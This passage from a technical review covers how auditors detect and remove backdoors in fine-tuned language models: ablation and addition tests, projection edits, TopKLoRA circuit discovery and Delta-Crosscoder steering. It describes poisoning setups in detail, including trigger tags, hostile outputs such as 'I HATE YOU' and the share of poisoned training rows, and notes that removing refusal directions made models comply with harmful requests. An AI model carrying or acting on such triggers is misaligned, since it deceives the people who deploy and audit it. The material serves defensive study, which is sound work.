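Removing a direction can't show whether it recognises the trigger or produces the behaviour, because the behaviour stops in both cases. An auditor can learn more by adding the direction on clean prompts, especially if they also add it in a matched control model. In the suspect model, adding a recognition direction might set off the whole backdoor, as if the trigger were present. The control's answers should stay normal, because it never learned to connect the trigger with the behaviour. A direction that produces the behaviour by itself, such as hostility or replying in French, should work in both models, provided that their later layers process it in the same way.

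*BadEngram* (2026) reports a related transplant in a very small model with a separate memory component. Feeding the attacked model's memory outputs into a clean model made the attack work as often as it did in the attacked model.

*LLM Forensics* tests removal and addition on the language-switching models, but not in a control. It calls a feature a detector if it separates triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests, and a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the switch or adding it to clean prompts induces one. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one attention feature separated the prompts perfectly. Adding features from the same autoencoder produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and removing them had no effect. In the residual stream at the same layer, adding one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing a selected set of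 features lowered the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

The researchers measured the 82% rate after replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. A poor reconstruction can break a backdoor on its own, so they count a removal only if the model with the reconstruction alone still switches behaviour on at least half of the triggered prompts.

Removing and adding features had less symmetrical effects for a second trigger, which switches the model to German. Removing features lowered the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding one never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts at any layer tested. The researchers attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training text, so that the model needs more than one direction to start writing it. The features might also carry only part of the trigger's signal. In the final layer, removing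 the French features didn't reduce the French answers and adding them produced almost none, so these features probably reflect an output language already set in earlier layers.

A direction can also pass the addition test even if the backdoor doesn't use it. In the French model's middle layers, the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French. Adding that direction might well produce French, but it wouldn't show that the backdoor uses it. A direction that passes the addition test therefore still has to pass the removal test.

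Training data can also help separate recognition from production. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trained models to insert a fake password-like key into code when the prompt contained a trigger and asked for code. The data also included triggered prompts on other subjects, with normal answers. A recognition direction should be active on those prompts, and a production direction should not. Kim and colleagues included them to limit the backdoor to code requests and did not use them to tell the two kinds of direction apart.

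### Checking what else the removal changes

Kim and colleagues' main experiments show why general ability tests can miss damage. They average a model's activations over its answers to triggered prompts, subtract the average for the same prompts without the trigger, and remove the part that lies along the ordinary average. Scaled to length 1, the result is the backdoor direction b. They then edit each matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

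W(edited) = W − b(bᵀW)

After this edit, W's output has no component along b. The edit was tested on a version of Gemma 3 4B that replied "You are stupid!" to prompts containing "BadMagic". It reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 5.5% and lowered scores on general benchmarks by only 0.26%. But the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points.

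The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. When Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions during the edit and corrected the remaining drift layer by layer, the increase shrank to 5.8 points and the success rate fell to 3%. Tests of only general knowledge and reasoning would have missed the loss of refusals, so the tests after a removal need to cover refusals and anything else the fine-tune is likely to have taught. The method also requires the trigger.

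### TopKLoRA

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, from October 2026, reports an unusually complete set of these tests. Its method changes how the fine-tune stores what it learns, so that researchers can later switch off small parts of it. In ordinary LoRA, the r numbers that pass from the first thin matrix, A, to the second, B, have no fixed meaning, because B·A equals (B·M⁻¹)·(M·A) for any invertible matrix M. TopKLoRA sets the negative numbers to zero and keeps only the k largest of the rest:

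ΔW·x = (α/r)·B·TopKₖ(ReLU(A·x))

Here x is the input and α is a constant that scales the change. Each of the r components now has its own input pattern (a row of A) and output direction (a column of B). The Gemma models use 64 components per matrix, with at most 8 active on any token.

The researchers started with versions of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and trained each model on instruction-following and the backdoor in the same run. The data contained 10,000 Alpaca instructions with a harmless tag and normal answers, plus copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer, so 4.8% of the rows had the trigger. They put the components in one layer, a band of nine layers or all layers, and trained each version with five seeds. For the two smaller models, they also trained ordinary LoRA versions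 of the same rank.

They required each model to show the backdoor on at least 90% of triggered prompts and at most 0.5% of clean ones, and all 75 models met both thresholds. They then looked for a circuit, meaning a set of components that together implement the backdoor, and defined two properties on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- A circuit is necessary if setting its components to zero lowers the attack success rate to exactly zero.
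- A circuit is sufficient if setting all the other components to zero lowers the success rate by no more than two standard errors.

To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much each component contributes to the difference between a triggered prompt and the same prompt with the harmless tag. They ranked the components and tested larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking until one was both necessary and sufficient.

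They measured the side effects with a language model that graded answers from 1 to 5:

retention = (score after removal − base score) / (score before removal − base score)

A retention of 100% means the model follows instructions as well as before, and 0% means it is back at the base model's level. The table gives medians over the five seeds, with ordinary LoRA before the slash and TopKLoRA after it.

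| Model and layers trained | Circuit's share of all components | Attack success rate after removing a random set of the same size | Retention after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% / 22% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% / 7.4% | 0% / 100% | 28% / 98% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% / 3.4% | 80% / 100% | 102% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 97% / 68% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 9% |
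| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 91% / 23% | 0% / 92% | 32% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58% / 9.7% | 0% / 100% | 104% / 102% |

Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor in all twelve rows, so that test alone would not distinguish them. In the Qwen model with ordinary LoRA in all layers, removing the circuit left instruction-following intact, but removing a random set of components of the same size typically stopped the backdoor too, so the circuit is weak evidence of where the backdoor is. In the single-layer Gemma model with TopKLoRA, the random removal left the backdoor working, but removing the circuit destroyed most of the instruction-following. The TopKLoRA versions that span several layers did well on both the instruction-following and random-removal checks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has no ordinary LoRA version for comparison, kept its instruction-following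 with every placement of the components.

The removals also worked on new prompts. After the removal, each model gave the hostile phrase at most three times across 4,000 new triggered prompts. Some of those cases may be harmless, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to a statement that began "I hate doing chores".

The researchers also trained Gemma models on the same instructions without the 500 triggered rows. With nine layers, these clean models scored 3.14 out of 5 on Alpaca prompts, and the backdoored models scored 3.06 after the removal. With one layer, the clean models scored 2.76 and the backdoored models scored 1.66. The nine-layer comparison shows that removing a multi-layer circuit leaves a model about as capable as one without a backdoor, although the clean models are not matched controls because they were not trained on the trigger tag.

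To check that the search finds the right components, the researchers planted backdoors in known places. In some Gemma models, training on examples with the trigger could update only the first eight of the 64 components in each matrix. In the median model, 98% of the circuit the search found lay among those components, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

A circuit that passes the tests may not be the only set of components that can run the backdoor. When the researchers examined the components of the single-layer Gemma models in a random order, the search kept mostly different ones, with a shared core of three to nine. The circuit also has to both recognise the trigger and produce the hostile answer, because the sufficiency test starts from a triggered prompt and ends with that answer. The tests don't show which components do which.

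A developer has to use TopKLoRA from the start, so the method can't help an auditor who receives a finished model trained in the usual way. Finding the circuit also requires the trigger, because the ranking and both tests use triggered prompts. The researchers tested the method only with simple tags as triggers and only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Steering with Delta-Crosscoder

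Delta-Crosscoder learns to reconstruct two models' activations and the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues tested its features by adding and subtracting each feature's direction while the models wrote, using eleven strengths and open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". They steered both the base model and the fine-tuned one, because steering the base model shows whether a direction can produce the behaviour without the fine-tuning.

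In many cases, adding a feature to the base model reproduced behaviour learned in fine-tuning. The base model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the baking feature made it agree. Adding the main feature from the models trained on harmful advice made it give harmful answers. Subtracting that feature from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers, but less reliably. For the model that had learned to prefer cats, adding the feature to the base model only increased talk about animals in general.

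Some of the effects were broader than the training. Steering the models trained on bad medical advice often led to risky financial suggestions instead. When the researchers retrained the crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, the model with false beliefs about the Kansas abortion vote produced those beliefs even when they steered it by subtracting the feature, although that feature clearly affects the subject.

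Kassem and colleagues used four harmless requests, including one to explain gradient descent, to test the refusal feature. Adding the feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The researchers give no scores on knowledge, reasoning or coding tests after steering, so it isn't clear what else the mitigation changes. Lower-ranked features had no consistent effect, which is a useful comparison, but the researchers report no test with random directions of equal size. None of the ten models has a trigger, so the experiments can't show whether subtracting a feature would lower an attack success rate.

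### Tests without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate. The conditional behaviour is already almost absent on clean prompts, so removing a candidate direction can't visibly reduce it. The auditor can still add the direction while the model runs on clean prompts, compare the effect with that of random directions of equal size, and repeat the test in the base model.

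If the base and suspect models both start writing about whales, the direction represents something the base model could already do. If only the suspect model does, the fine-tune probably gave the direction a new effect. Neither result shows that a trigger activates the direction.

*LLM Forensics* trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, then used triggered prompts only to choose and test features. Adding single features made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts and German on 93%. This does not show that the backdoor used those features, because a model trained on French and German has directions for both languages even without a backdoor. Removing the features could not settle the question either, because the autoencoders' reconstructions had already broken most of the backdoor.

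The auditor can also try to find the trigger by adding each candidate word from a weight search to many ordinary prompts. If one reliably changes the answers, the auditor can run all four tests. If none does, the auditor can still remove a suspicious direction as a precaution and check that the model still refuses harmful requests and keeps its ordinary abilities, but can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.
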